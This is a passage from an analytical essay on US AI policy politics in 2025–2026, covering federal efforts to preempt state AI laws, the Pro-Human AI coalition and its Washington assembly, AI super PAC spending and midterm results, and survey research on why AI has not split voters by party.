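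Republicans circulated new language that November, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported, but could not get it into the annual defense bill. The administration then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three steps:

- In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would also lose some broadband money.
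- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act.

None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but pressure from Washington may have helped weaken Colorado's act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies on notices. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Polis had doubted the original law when he signed it in 2024, and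 the legislature had already delayed it, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for the change.

The main proposal in Congress now leaves more power to the states. The Obernolte–Trahan text of June 2026, with its three-year freeze, was only a discussion draft meant to gather comments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported. In July the two sponsors moved the draft's audits and transparency reports into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The Act's preemption clause covers only new state duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

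On November 19 Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption". State laws with stronger protections than the federal law would stay in force, and the federal law would override weaker ones. If the federal law required one audit a year, for example, a state could still require two.

A floor would satisfy the safety and consumer groups that asked Senate leaders in September to let states go further. The industry would gain much less, because companies would still face different rules in different states. Republicans might then lose interest, and Trump could veto the bill. Broadband Breakfast also lists which state laws would count as more protective among the open questions. As of early December 2026, Congress has not preempted state AI laws, and unions, consumer groups, EPIC and populists in both parties still oppose a rule that would cancel the stronger ones.

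### The Declaration and the Assembly

In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute tried to give many of the groups fighting preemption a statement they could support, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. According to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, it calls for protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable.

The listed supporters range from PauseAI and Public Citizen to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The list includes no construction unions or major environmental groups. The groups on the right are mostly family and religious organizations, and there is no Republican counterpart to Progressive Democrats of America.

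Humans First, led by the conservative activist Amy Kremer, organizes Trump's own supporters. In May it sent Trump a letter making its case, with Bannon's support. It has also been running a 35-stop "Data Center Revolt" bus tour. Trump might listen to Kremer, which gives her an advantage over Sanders.

The two wings met in Washington on September 15, at the institute's invitation-only Pro-Human Assembly. Bannon and Sanders spoke one after the other. The program also included the AFL-CIO president, Liz Shuler; Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union; Senator Blackburn; San Francisco's Catholic archbishop; and Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a child-safety bill. Trades like this could easily divide the coalition, because supporters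 of preemption can offer each group something it wants.

The Assembly also launched a coalition of more than 50 organizations that plans to lobby state legislatures in January, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026). The site, run by a small Trotskyist party, objected to the whole event, arguing that Sanders and the union leaders were making the far right respectable and diverting anger away from Trump. It pointed out that Kremer's previous group organized the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021, shortly before the attack on the Capitol.

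The World Socialist Web Site opposes Sanders and most union leaders on nearly everything, so its anger is not evidence that the coalition lost any members over the Assembly. Its objection is harder to dismiss, because a union with many immigrant members has to explain why its president shared a program with Blackburn, who has promised mass deportations. The union could answer that speakers at a joint event endorse only the event's demands, but the antipornography feminists could have said the same, and it did not protect them.

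Critics on the right similarly complain that conservatives who join are helping Democrats and their donors control AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that in the Kansas Senate race, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future bought an ad that praised AI and warned that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit." The Republican it supported lost, but so did many other Republicans that night, so the result is weak evidence of whether the ad worked.

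### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI political committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Most of the money came from two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors are Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself donated to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money go to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

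The most expensive fight was the New York primary that Alex Bores lost in June. According to Sataua, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Gage says Bores's supporters spent $21.3 million, but Sledge reports that figure as the two networks' combined spending, which fits the separate counts better.

Bores's defeat was not a clear rejection of AI regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir, which suggests that the group did not expect voters to punish him for regulating AI.

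The table shows the Bores race and seven general election races, with figures from Sataua and White. A dash means they report no money from that side.

| Race | Industry money | Safety money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | — | Graham lost |
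| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | — | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd District | — | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost in November |
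| Colorado 8th District | — | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | — | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Party explains these results better than AI-related spending does. Republicans lost six of the seven general elections, whichever network supported them. Working with both parties also had a drawback in the Florida and Alabama races, where Public First spent heavily on Republicans whom the Democrats in the coalition were trying to defeat.

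The industry got its worst results where it spent the most money. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," beat her by more than four points. According to Sledge, only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. That month, Stan reports, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

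The industry's losses in November do not prove that voters wanted AI restricted. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress, and the local votes on data centers support that. But AI was rarely the headline issue, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). The industry's many victories in safe seats should not impress legislators either. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency committees give small sums to near-certain winners to raise their own success rate.

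Safety campaigners have begun to make threats of their own. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October Guardrails Action warned candidates they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation.

### What happens to a movement when its party wins

A movement can shrink when the party its members support wins an election. The political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas surveyed 5,398 people at American antiwar demonstrations from 2007 to 2009. In those years the largest rallies shrank from hundreds of thousands of people to hundreds, although the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan went on and President Obama sent more troops to Afghanistan. Democrats left the movement, and Heaney and Rojas concluded that hostility to President George W. Bush and his party had drawn many of them to the protests,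 so they stopped coming once Democrats were in power.

Some opponents of the AI companies may also be protesting mainly against Trump and the billionaires around him. The antiwar movement held one of its largest rallies two months after Democrats won Congress in November 2006, and it declined most steeply after Obama's election. If the AI coalition follows the same course, it will be most at risk after the 2028 presidential election, when a Democratic victory could lead current protesters to stop.

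Conservative members give the AI coalition some protection because a Democratic victory is no reason for them to relax. But they face a different pressure once Democratic leaders in Congress propose AI rules, because a Republican who supports the rules will be helping the other party succeed.

### Why AI has not divided voters by party

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked why parties had not fought over AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by an invented politician. A control group read nothing.

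In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent said they would sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements also brought opinions closer together. People who already liked the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, while those who disliked it reacted more to the optimistic one.

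Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI discourages people from acting, which may explain why politicians avoid it. That conclusion is broad, given that they report the effect for statements that mention AI's benefits. Campaigners who only warn about AI might not discourage people in this way. Only about 3 percent of the sample went on to sign a petition on Change.org. Of those, 52 percent chose the balanced petition and 36 percent the pessimistic one.

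The larger limitation is that the politician was fictional. Voters often take their positions from leaders they trust, and these participants could not tell whether the speaker was on their side. A statement by Trump or Sanders might have pushed Republicans and Democrats apart.

Opinion on climate change shows how quickly an issue can split voters by party. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, after a decade in which party leaders took opposite sides, the gap was more than 30 percentage points.

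AI could become a partisan issue in the same way. YouGov already finds liberals much more worried than conservatives that AI will end humanity. If the Democratic Congress passes an AI bill and Trump vetoes it, Republicans will have a simple signal about which side to take. Bannon and Blackburn could weaken that signal by continuing to support restrictions, so their value to the coalition goes beyond the votes they bring. Large job losses could also keep AI from becoming partisan if they affected both parties' voters.

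### Blocking bills and passing them

The coalition has a much better record of stopping federal bills than of passing them. It helped defeat the moratorium in July 2025 and keep preemption out of the defense bill that winter, and the three-year freeze never became law. It has not won a federal law that requires audits of advanced AI, makes companies liable for catastrophes or restricts superintelligence.

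The coalition has blocked legislation partly because most contested bills fail in Congress. Preemption needed 60 Senate votes as part of the defense bill, and a bill to restrict AI would normally need them too. The July 2025 vote is stronger evidence of the coalition's influence, because the tax and spending bill needed only a simple majority, which Republicans had.

Blocking legislation also requires less agreement than passing it. Hawley and the teachers' union can both reject a freeze on state laws, but to pass a bill they would have to agree on who does the testing, what happens to a company that fails, and whether the rules cover discrimination.

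Left and right can pass laws together when they agree on a bill's text and no powerful industry fights it. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Koch network both supported the First Step Act, which shortened some federal prison sentences, and the Senate passed it 87 to 12. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House vote was 409 to 2, and several large technology companies supported the bill.

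Limits on advanced AI would cost the companies far more than removing such images. The coalition therefore has better prospects in state legislatures, where it needs neither 60 senators nor Trump's signature. California has already passed a safety law that part of the industry opposed. Defeating preemption made this state strategy possible, but the strategy would lose much of its value if Congress later overrode the state laws.
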